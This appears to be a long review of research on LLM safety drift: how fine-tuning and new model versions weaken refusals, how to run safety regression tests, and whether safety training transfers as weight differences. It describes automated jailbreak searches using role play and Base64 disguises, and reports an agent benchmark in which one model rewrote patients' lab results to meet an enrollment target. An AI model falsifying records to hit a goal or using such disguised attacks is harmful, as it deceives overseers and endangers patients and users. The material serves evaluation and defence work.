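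In one of two case studies, Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam barely moved, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A developer who tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

In the other case, they trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and here the general safety test missed both the damage and a weakness already present in the original model. The refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending decisions, the share of answers that cited attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The original model refused just 8.3% of those prompts, and the fine-tuned one refused none.

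### How stable are the scores?

Studies disagree partly because they measure safety differently. In SafeTune's controlled experiments, one medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another common test set. An auditor who used only HarmBench might have approved the model.

Two studies from the National Research Council Canada even reach different conclusions about whether longer training makes drift worse. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama and a Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly for up to five epochs, producing 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe instructions and measured the share it fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every configuration, and further epochs either raised it more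 or left it high.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five datasets. Safety tended to fall in the first two epochs and then improve. By the end of training, the two 8B models produced harmful answers about as often as before fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B did so less often. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe on average.

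The results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Fraser and colleagues counted fulfilled requests, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mostly used Llama Guard, a model that flags harmful content. A model can comply with a badly worded request in a harmless way, which counts against it on the first measure but not on the second. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-3.2-1B, harmful content fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose. SafeTune's figures come from refusals after one epoch, so they don't show whether longer training would have repaired the damage.

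The choice of prompts can also change whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on one of the team's four sets of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

A fine-tuned model may also stop giving meaningful answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, and it began to answer requests for harmful help with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. The model had become useless in conversation, but a single letter contains no harmful information. The researchers recommend measuring perplexity, which is high when text is incoherent, alongside safety. Reading a few dozen answers would also reveal the problem.

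### Why harmless training weakens refusals

One explanation is that safety training changes very little. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found that three safety-training methods all made only minimal changes to the weights of the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. Seth and colleagues describe a common account, based on findings like this, in which safety occupies a low-rank subspace, meaning a small number of independent directions in which the weights can move. In this account, a later fine-tune pushes the weights in many directions, including some of those few, and overwrites part of the safety training.

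Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes how the model begins its answers. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Safety training may work mainly by making openings such as "I cannot" more likely after a harmful request, and the rest of the refusal then follows from the opening. Fine-tuning on data in which every response starts directly with the answer makes such openings less likely, and once the model has begun to comply, it tends to continue. Han and Takahashi list this "shallow alignment" among the causes proposed in earlier research. It would explain why Qi and colleagues needed so few examples of obedient answers.

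Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same method as before. The model ended up far less harmful than when it was fine-tuned on the datasets' original answers. With Dolly, one epoch even made it slightly safer. So the damage comes mostly from the new content or style of the answers rather than from updating the weights. The result fits both explanations, since a model's own answers would barely move its weights and would preserve its usual openings.

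The two explanations suggest different remedies. If safety has its own directions in the weights, a developer could protect those directions and let training change everything else. SafeLoRA, which is based on this idea, treats the weight difference between the base model and the instruct model as the safety subspace. After fine-tuning, it compares each LoRA update with its projection onto that subspace and replaces the update with the projection if the two differ too much.

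Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA did not consistently preserve refusals without making the model worse at its new task, which it should do if safety and skill were neatly separate. Among the safest SafeLoRA checkpoints, the one for Llama-3.2-1B on science questions cut harmful answers from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 46.3%. Safety and accuracy both improved for Qwen3-4B on mathematics, and both got worse for Qwen3-8B on science.

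In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe and colleagues (2026) searched five Llama and Qwen models for weight directions that served safety and could be separated from general learning. They found that the two were highly entangled, and concluded that defences built on a separate safety subspace face fundamental limits. Removing the part of an update that harms safety would also remove some of what the model was supposed to learn.

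*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) offers some indirect support. Its method selects training examples that improve a target skill while disturbing other behaviour as little as possible. When the target was medical questions, most of the examples that helped also affected truthfulness or social bias, and limiting these side effects reduced medical accuracy somewhat. In another setting, the target skill improved without significant side effects, so how closely a skill is tied to other behaviour seems to depend on the task. However, these experiments measured truthfulness and bias, and refusals may behave differently.

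Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, raise a different objection to protecting weights alone. A layer with weights W turns incoming activations h into an output f(Wh). If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW and the incoming activations by Δh, the output changes by approximately

f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW h₀),

where W₀ and h₀ are the original values, f′ is the slope of f, and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. Even if ΔW is zero, the first term can change the output, so a protected layer may still behave differently.

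The argument holds for one layer but is weaker for a whole network. With the same prompt, a layer's incoming activations can change only if fine-tuning has altered something earlier in the model. Freezing every weight would therefore prevent drift, but it would also prevent fine-tuning. Practical defences have to let some weights change, and Peng and colleagues show how those changes can affect layers that the defence was meant to protect.

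The low-rank account and the entanglement finding may both be partly right. Suppressing a single direction in a model's activations can remove many refusals, so refusal seems to depend on a narrow mechanism. But the weights that produce this direction may also be used for other tasks. If so, fine-tuning could easily damage refusal by accident, and it would be hard to protect refusal without restricting what else the model can learn.

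Auditors can't yet measure the refusal direction instead of testing the model. Han and Takahashi compared each derivative's refusal direction with that of its instruct model, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the two directions are identical. The values ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the Llama models and were only weakly related to the overall loss across the four axes. Sushi-Coder's refusal direction had hardly moved, yet the model lost 13.5 points on Safety.

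### What a base model's safety report can tell a user

A developer's safety report describes the checkpoint the developer tested. If a fine-tuned model was built from that exact checkpoint, users can learn from the report what the model could do, what it would refuse, and where it was already weak before the fine-tune.

Even when the parent is correctly identified, a report on it doesn't show how often the derivative refuses. In SafeTune's experiments, Llama-3.2-3B refused 78.1% of prompts, while its five fine-tunes refused between 13.6% and 72.5% of the same prompts. A user would do better to run the parent and the derivative on the same prompts with the same judges, including harmless requests and some from the field where the model will be used. The comparison shows the direction and rough size of the change, even when the absolute scores are doubtful.

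The results apply only to the file the user tested. If the maker retrains the derivative, even with the same data and settings, the new checkpoint needs its own test. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed. After four epochs, the share of unsafe instructions the model fulfilled could be from 73% to 82%.

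## Is a newer version of a model at least as safe as the one it replaces?

Fine-tuners adjust a finished model, but the original developer can change nearly everything in a new version, including its design, training data and safety recipe, and may train it from scratch. Newer models have tended to be safer over a span of years, but a single upgrade can make a model less safe, and a version that is safer overall may still handle some kinds of request worse.

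### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, attacked one instruct model from each of the four generations of Google's Gemma. An automated search started from the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and disguised them, for example with role play or Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. It kept the best attack for each combination of disguise and type of harm, then altered and combined those attacks to find better ones. An attack counted as successful only if a small Llama model labelled the answer as harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran the search three times per model with different random seeds.

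The table gives the ASR for the 400 original requests, then the average ASR for the attacks the search produced, with the standard deviation across runs. The last two columns show two types of harm.

| Model | Size | Original requests | After the search | Cybercrime | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7B | 5.2% | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 70.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 5.2% | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 47.2% | 16.7% |
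| Gemma 3 | 12B | 11.3% | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 4.6% | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 1.9% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 had a higher ASR than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. Its lowest ASR was 32.9%, while Gemma 2's highest was 30.6%. With three runs per model, the difference between Gemma 3 and Gemma 2 is not statistically significant. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of these separate the groups completely, so the probability of complete separation by chance is 0.10. With five runs per model, there would be 252 possible divisions, and that probability would fall to 0.008.

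Gemma 4 was the safest overall and resisted nearly all the cybercrime attacks, but misinformation attacks probably succeeded more often against it than against Gemma 2. The misinformation figure is uncertain because its standard deviation was 30.9 points.

Mitra suggests that image support, new in Gemma 3, may have disturbed its safety training. But Gemma 4 also handles images, and changes to the training data or methods could explain the result just as well. The models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate safety training. In the table, the ASR for the 400 unaltered requests also more than doubled, which suggests that a fixed test set would have caught the rise in Gemma 3, although Mitra argues that it would have missed it.

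### Agents, images and code

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models working as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an agent that works honestly would miss a target. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the lab results of the 25 who did not. Each scenario comes in two wordings, so each model completes 80 runs. Four judge models score each run for severity from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counts as misbehaviour.

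| Family | Versions | Weights | Old | New | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | Closed | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | Closed | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | Open | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | Open | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | Closed | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | Open | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
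| MiniMax M | 2 → 2.7 | Open | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | Closed | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | Closed | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

Misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, but only the rises in Grok and GPT are too large for sampling noise to explain. For the four open-weight families, 80 runs were too few to show whether misbehaviour had become more or less common. Average severity did fall clearly in two of them, from 1.96 to 0.92 for GLM and from 1.68 to 1.37 for MiniMax.

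Models from two of the same companies also got worse in a test that included images. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave 726 harmful prompts, half of them with images, to four models and later to their successors. Human annotators rated the answers, producing 82,256 ratings. The attack success rate rose from 4.3% for GPT-4o to 26.2% for GPT-5 on text prompts, and from 6.7% to 27.4% on prompts with images. Claude Sonnet's rate rose from below 3% in version 3.5 to between 19% and 20% in version 4.5. Mistral's Pixtral improved, and Alibaba's Qwen hardly changed.

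The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. The paper's summary puts the overall rise for GPT at 8%, but its figures for the two models imply a rise of more than 20 points. The team also used 17 annotators in the first round and 12 in the second, so stricter raters could account for part of the difference. But GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave fewer flat refusals than their predecessors, which fits a real increase.

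Safety can also mean writing code that attackers can't exploit. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) followed seven model families, five of them open-weight, through three successive releases. They had each of 32 models attempt 119 programming tasks 100 times, then ran all 380,800 resulting programs to test whether each one worked and whether it withstood a simulated attack.

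In every family, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the first, although the middle release was sometimes worse than its predecessor. For Qwen, the share of tasks on which 50 attempts produced a working program but no secure one rose by 7.4 percentage points in the middle release, then fell in the next. The rises for Z.ai and Moonshot were smaller. Qwen's middle model was a coding specialist, so it may not have been a like-for-like replacement, but a developer might well have chosen it for this kind of work.

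Some new weaknesses came from more sophisticated code. In one task, the program has to search a text for something the user supplies. Earlier flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that searched for the input as plain text. The newest ones wrote code that treats the input as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match, so an attacker can submit a pattern that takes the computer a very long time to process. The average still improved, so a developer who looked only at that would have missed this weakness.

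### The trend over several years

The best evidence that newer models are safer comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, which covers 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. Each model operated a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as one to ignore an emergency alarm. Newer models broke medical ethics less often, with a Spearman correlation of −0.612, where −1 would mean that every model was safer than all those released before it. The correlation was −0.463 among open-weight models and −0.403 among proprietary ones. For open-weight models, the trend remained after the researchers controlled for model size.

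Individual versions can still get worse, as in the setbacks above, because a correlation of −0.463 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the models' ranks. Claude and GPT models improved fairly steadily, while Gemini and Qwen models did not. But GPT and Claude got worse in the tests by Ford and colleagues, so whether a family improves or gets worse can depend on what the test measures.

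Some of the improvement came with more over-refusal. Among seven Claude models, the safer versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions (correlation −0.893), and seven Gemini models showed nearly the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3% of harmless instructions, far more than later Gemini releases. Comparing two versions therefore requires testing harmless requests as well.

### How to test for a safety regression

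A regression test runs both versions on the same prompts, with the same settings and judge, and compares the results prompt by prompt. Suppose an auditor does this with 1,000 harmful prompts. The old version fails on 100 of them and the new one on 90, so the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 10% to 9%.

| | New version safe | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 840 | 60 |
| Old version fails | 70 | 30 |

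The new version fixes 70 of the old version's failures but fails on 60 prompts that the old version handled safely. Those 60 make up two thirds of its failures. If most of them concern self-harm, a company that runs a chatbot for teenagers should probably not upgrade, even though the new version has fewer failures overall.

The difference between 70 and 60 is also weak evidence of overall progress. If the two versions were equally safe, each of the 130 prompts on which they differ would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 43% of the time. The same totals of 100 and 90 could also come from 10 fixes and no new failures. In that case the probability would be only 0.2%, and the auditor could be confident that the new version was safer on prompts of this kind.

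Some apparent regressions are due to chance, because models usually choose each token partly at random and the same version may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which this randomness changed the safety decision on about a quarter of prompts. An auditor can measure it by running the old version twice. If the two runs differ on nearly 130 of the 1,000 prompts, the upgrade may have changed very little. Collecting several answers per prompt, as Chang and colleagues did with 20, gives a failure rate for each prompt and makes real changes easier to see.

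The old and new versions of a model also need to be scored with the same definition of failure. In the first version of the Gemma paper, Mitra counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Measured that way, Gemma 3's attack success rate is 68.7% instead of 33.7%, and the rates for all four models are two to three times as high. Many of the extra answers were harmless, so a new model version that replaced refusals with harmless explanations would look less safe on this measure.

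Counting only harmful answers makes the result depend more on the judge. When Mitra had a larger Llama model check a sample of 52 answers, it agreed with the original judge on 96.2% of refusals but confirmed only 74% of the "harmful" labels. Refusals can also be hard to recognise. In Chang and colleagues' study, the average non-refusal rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8% after the judge's results were checked against human labels. Reporting both the harmful-answer rate and the refusal rate shows whether a new version has become more harmful or merely refuses less.

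Some tests can avoid the problem by checking what actually happened. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 212 tasks that each contain a trap, such as a malicious software package. For example, the researchers give the agent a fake password and check a server's records to see whether the password arrived there. They also pair each trap with a harmless version of the same task. If a model can't do the harmless version, they leave the pair out of its safety score, so that it doesn't look safe just because it is incompetent.

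An auditor also has to know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores only because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. With open weights, an auditor can compare the old and new versions without outside filters.

The number of models a tester needs depends on the question. An auditor can find out which of two released checkpoints is safer by testing just those two, repeating the sampling and any attack search with different seeds. But a developer who wants to know whether a new training recipe is safer has to train several models with it, because a single one may be unusually good or bad. When Chang and colleagues compared pairs of data recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of six models per recipe. Few developers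 could afford six full training runs. Pretraining a single 7B model took about 15,000 GPU-hours in earlier research that Chang and colleagues cite.

### Why old attacks miss new weaknesses

A developer may save attacks that worked on earlier versions and run them on each new one. This shows whether the old faults are gone, but it can make the new model look safer than it is. Mitra replayed the attacks from each Gemma generation on the other three, and only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded, compared with 12.3% to 33.7% on the model they came from. On Gemma 4, the older attacks succeeded at most 2.8% of the time, less often than the 400 undisguised requests (4.6%). A fresh search then raised Gemma 4's attack success rate to 12.3%, so replaying the old attacks had missed most of what an attacker could find.

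The choice of measure matters even more here, because counting non-refusals overstates harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16 across the four models. Gemma 3, for example, did not refuse 44% to 46% of the attacks replayed on it, which would suggest that old attacks still worked well.

A model's weaknesses can change from one version to the next even if the developer changes nothing on purpose. For each of 25 collections of pretraining data, Chang and colleagues took three one-billion-parameter base models that differed only in the random seed. They safety-trained each base model in two separate runs, using the same examples in a different order, to make 150 models. They then tested the models on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, and correlated the models' non-refusal rates prompt by prompt.

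| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed the pattern of weaknesses nearly as much as pretraining on different data. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A version that reuses its predecessor's base model and safety recipe will therefore probably have many of the same weak points. If the developer pretrains from scratch, red-teamers have to look for new ones.

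A correlation of 0.811 is still high, though, and old prompts still have some use. The jailbreaks that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on another model trained on the same data. Mitra's attacks probably carried over so badly because the search had tailored them to one target. The models in the larger experiment were also very small, and bigger ones may behave differently.

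Fixed test sets have other limits. According to *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused most of 97 prompts from the public test set SORRY-Bench, but rewording the prompts produced 312 apparent switches from refusal to compliance. *AIR-BENCH Live* updated an older set of prompts and found the new ones harder on average, so an ageing test can make models look safer than they are. Developers may also train on public test prompts. Chang and colleagues had to drop some test prompts that also appeared in Tülu 3's safety data.

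A sensible regression test would therefore include the old prompts, so that the auditor can compare the two versions' results on each prompt, and a new attack search on both versions. The two searches need the same amount of effort, since a longer search will usually find more attacks.

### Certifying an update in advance

All these tests take place after the developer has made the new version. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, propose a way to guarantee beforehand that an update can't make a chosen property worse than a set limit. The developer picks a measure φ for which lower is better, such as the error rate on a task, and a limit δ. The method then looks for a region T around the current weights such that

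E[ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ for every set of weights θ′ in T,

where x is an input, y is the correct answer, and E is the average over all data of the relevant kind. The developer can then train on anything, with any method. If the new weights end up outside the region, the developer moves them to the nearest point inside it.

In practice the region is a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. If a weight may range from 0.4 to 0.6 and training moves it to 0.75, the method sets it back to 0.6. To check a whole box at once, the method does the network's arithmetic with ranges instead of single numbers. An input of 2 multiplied by a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a result between 0.8 and 1.2, and a second layer with the same weight range turns that into 0.32 to 0.72. The final ranges give an upper limit on the error that any weights in the box could produce. An optimizer enlarges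 the box as long as this limit stays acceptable.

The guarantee holds only if the original model already meets the limit and the measure has a fixed minimum and maximum. The network's activation functions, which transform the numbers between layers, must also never fall as their input rises. The activation functions in Llama, Qwen and Gemma dip slightly before they rise, so these models would need one of the workarounds the paper mentions.

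The test examples must also be independent random draws from the data that the guarantee covers. Because the developer has only a sample of N examples, the limit needs a safety margin. For a measure between 0 and 1 and a confidence of 1 − β, the margin is

√( ln(1/β) / 2N ).

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. Certifying a failure rate of at most 10% therefore requires the worst-case failure rate in the box to be at most 6.1% on the sample.

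Random sampling is a poor model of jailbreaks because attackers choose the prompts most likely to work. The guarantee also covers only the average failure rate, so an update could introduce 60 new failures in 1,000 prompts and still meet a certified limit of 10%, provided that it fixed enough old ones.

So far the method has worked only on small networks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified updates to a whole network only for a small classifier of handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. In their experiments with large language models, they froze the models and certified a single linear layer on top, which used the models' numerical summaries of text to detect hate speech or classify sentiment. They obtained useful guarantees for that layer but did not certify changes to a language model's own weights or test refusals. The calculated ranges become looser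 as networks get deeper and wider, so the early layers of a large model might have almost no room to change.

A box is also specific to one set of weights, so it can't cover a new version trained from scratch. It better suits small updates and fine-tuning by other people. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a publisher could use a box to let third parties adapt a model while preserving its alignment. But if the weights are open, nothing forces third parties to stay inside the box.

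## Can safety training be carried to the next version as a weight difference?

If a new base model has the same design as the old one, the developer can try to reuse the old post-training through simple arithmetic. The developer subtracts the old base model's weights from the old instruct model's weights and adds the result to the new base:

new instruct model ≈ new base + (old instruct model − old base).

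Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the old base model and 0.53 in the old instruct model, so post-training raised it by 0.03. If that weight is 0.46 in the new base model, the developer sets it to 0.49. The developer then repeats the calculation for every other weight. This requires no data or training.

Adding a weight difference can carry many skills from one model version to the next. There is much less evidence that it carries refusals, because almost none of the researchers who tried it tested for refusals.

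Transferring a weight difference also works only when the weights line up one to one, so both bases need the same number of layers and matrices of the same size. The four Gemma models that Mitra attacked differ in size, so nobody could subtract one from another. An outsider also needs the old base model, which Alibaba never published for Qwen 3 32B. Storage is less of an obstacle. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025), in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, compressed the weight difference for Llama 3.1 8B to about 3 gigabytes, a fifth of the full model's size. They stored only whether each weight rose or fell, plus a scale for each row or column.

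### Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025), Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues tried the method in both directions between two versions of Meta's 8B model. Moving the older version's weight difference to the newer base avoids repeating the post-training. Moving the newer version's difference to the older base, which they call backporting, helps users who have a reason to keep the older base, such as its skill in a particular language.

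The table shows five of their six benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and GPQA has difficult science questions.

| Model (8B) | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 difference | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 | 32.6 |
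| Llama 3.1 Instruct (official) | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5 | 55.6 | 17.3 | 66.7 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 difference | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 70.0 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct (official) | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 | 31.5 |

The Llama 3.1 base model mostly failed to follow instructions on IFEval, but with the 3.0 difference added, it followed them slightly better than Llama 3.1 Instruct. The gain on MATH was much smaller. The combined model scored 29.9, close to Llama 3.0 Instruct and far below Llama 3.1 Instruct. Adding the 3.1 difference to the 3.0 base model raised its MATH score from 17.3 to 44.7. Most of Meta's progress on MATH therefore came from better post-training, which a developer who reuses the 3.0 difference misses. The developer would also miss any improvement Meta made to refusals between the two versions.

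The team also backported the individual training stages of Tülu 3, which starts from the Llama 3.1 base, to the Llama 3.0 base. Adding the weight difference from supervised fine-tuning gave an IFEval score of 69.1, against 72.0 for the original Tülu model at that stage. After DPO, the backported model scored 82.9 and the original 81.7. Tülu 3's recipe includes safety prompts, so these differences must contain some safety training. But the team ran only the same six benchmarks, none of which shows whether the refusals transferred.

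### How close the two base models have to be

To find out when the method fails, Lin and colleagues treated five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B as successive versions. That pretraining has a long first stage on general web text and a short second stage on selected material. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, calculated the five weight differences, and added each one to the other checkpoints. The table gives GSM8K scores for three of the target checkpoints.

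| Difference added | End of stage 1 | Middle of stage 2 | End of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From early in stage 1 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From the middle of stage 1 | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From the end of stage 1 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From the middle of stage 2 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From the end of stage 2 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| None, fine-tuned directly | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

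Adding a weight difference from early in pretraining to the checkpoint from the middle of stage 2 lowered its score from 64.5 to 27.5. Adding one from the end of stage 1 instead raised the score to 68.6. The best transfer, between the two checkpoints in stage 2, did slightly better than fine-tuning the final checkpoint directly.

Lin and colleagues explain the pattern by linear mode connectivity. Imagine blending two models by averaging their weights, first with 90% of one and 10% of the other, then 80% and 20%, and so on. If every blend works about as well as the two originals, the models are linearly connected. In symbols, the error of the model with weights

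(1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

stays low for every α from 0 to 1, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights. If the blends in the middle work badly, the models have found different solutions, and a weight in one may do a different job from the weight in the same position in the other. Raising it by 0.03 could then have a quite different effect.

The team inferred this explanation from which transfers worked, but it can't fully explain the results. The distance between two checkpoints is the same in both directions, yet the weight difference from the end of stage 1 raised the later checkpoint's score by 4.1 points, while the reverse transfer lowered the earlier one's by 1.8. The researchers also found that transferred differences helped stronger base models more, which may explain the asymmetry.

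The choice of test also affects whether a transfer seems to have failed. The early weight difference cut the checkpoint's GSM8K score to 27.5 but raised its score on MATH500, a set of harder problems, from 11.6 to 19.2.

A transfer that works poorly on its own can still be a good starting point for more training. The final checkpoint scored 19.6 with the earliest weight difference added, but further fine-tuning brought it to 78.6, against 75.5 for fine-tuning without the transfer. A developer who still has the safety data could therefore save computing power by adding the old difference first and then training for fewer steps, though the new model would need just as much testing.

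### Param-Delta and the 95% figure

In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025), Cao, Wu and colleagues at Meta applied the same arithmetic to models of up to 70 billion parameters. Adding Llama 3's weight difference to the 70B Llama 3.1 base model produced a model that reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 instruct model's average score. They suggest that Llama 3.1's more comprehensive post-training could explain the gap.

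The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the old instruct model reaches it too. Over the 12 benchmarks in the comparison, Llama 3 70B Instruct averages 76.2, the combined model 75.9 and the official Llama 3.1 model 80.1. The first two differ by at most 2.4 points on any benchmark. At 8B, the old instruct model averages 58.9, the combined model 59.9 and the official model 66.3. If refusals behave like these skills, the combined model should refuse about as well as the old version. The developer still gets the new base's other improvements, such as more recent knowledge.

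Cao and colleagues also multiplied the weight difference by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 before adding it. Performance changed little over this range and mostly peaked near 1.

Combining two differences involved more of a trade-off. The researchers first added the full difference from a medical fine-tune of Llama 3 to the Llama 3.1 base. They then made a second model with half of that difference and half of Llama 3.1's own. The second model scored higher on IFEval (82.3 against 75.4) but lower on anatomy questions (75.6 against 84.4). Mixing a safety difference with a medical one may involve a similar trade-off, as may [patches for many derivatives of one base](#), such as *SafeGene* (2026).

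### Realigning the weights first

Two separately trained base models may learn similar features but store them in different places. The units within a layer have no natural order, because swapping two of them and making the matching swap in the next layer doesn't change what the network computes. If the old model's first unit does the same job as the new model's second, a change of +0.03 to the old first unit's weights should be applied to the new second unit's weights.

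Re-basin methods look for the reordering that makes the two models match best. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers have parallel parts called heads. The method pairs each head in the old model with a similar one in the new model, then matches the units within each pair. It applies the resulting reordering to the weight difference and adds the reordered difference to the new base.

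The researchers tried this on small image and text classifiers. On satellite photographs, adding the unaligned difference lowered the new model's accuracy by 7.6 points, while adding the realigned difference raised it by 5.0. On house numbers, the unaligned difference lowered accuracy by 22.0 points and the realigned one raised it by 3.6. Realignment prevented the losses, but the gains were small compared with what fine-tuning can achieve.

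*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, tested realignment on another pair of base models. Realignment raised accuracy on the satellite photographs only from 49.4% to 50.1%, while full fine-tuning reached 98.7%. The paper's new method uses a few labelled examples to work out which way each weight in the new model should move to reduce its error, then keeps only the parts of the old difference that point the same way. With one example per class, it reached 61.9%.

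For safety, the labelled examples could be harmful prompts with refusals, plus harmless prompts with ordinary answers so that the method doesn't favour refusing everything. Neither paper tests this. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) extends the approach to models of different widths, which matters more for transfer between families than between versions.

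### When an old adapter no longer fits

A LoRA adapter is also a weight difference, in compact form. It is easy to copy to a new version, but Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Heirloom* that copying can do considerable harm even when the design stays the same. They trained personal adapters on Qwen3-4B to predict which of 15 tags each of 19 people would give a film, then replaced the underlying model with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release with the same layers and vocabulary.

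The copied adapters loaded without trouble, but average accuracy fell 7.2 points from 58.9%, and 18 of the 19 people got worse predictions. The upgraded models got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. The adapters still did about 7 points better than one with no personal data. But a safety adapter that behaved this way would cause many more safety regressions than you would expect from the change in its average score.

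The weight difference can't be copied across larger upgrades. Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers instead of Qwen3-4B's 36, replaces three quarters of the attention layers with another kind, and has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens instead of 152,000. For an upgrade from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, Chen and colleagues tried a published method that converts an adapter's weights to fit the new model. The new model's accuracy was 8.9% with the converted adapter and 26.3% with no adapter. They had to reimplement the method because the released code didn't support these models, so the result may understate how well the method works.

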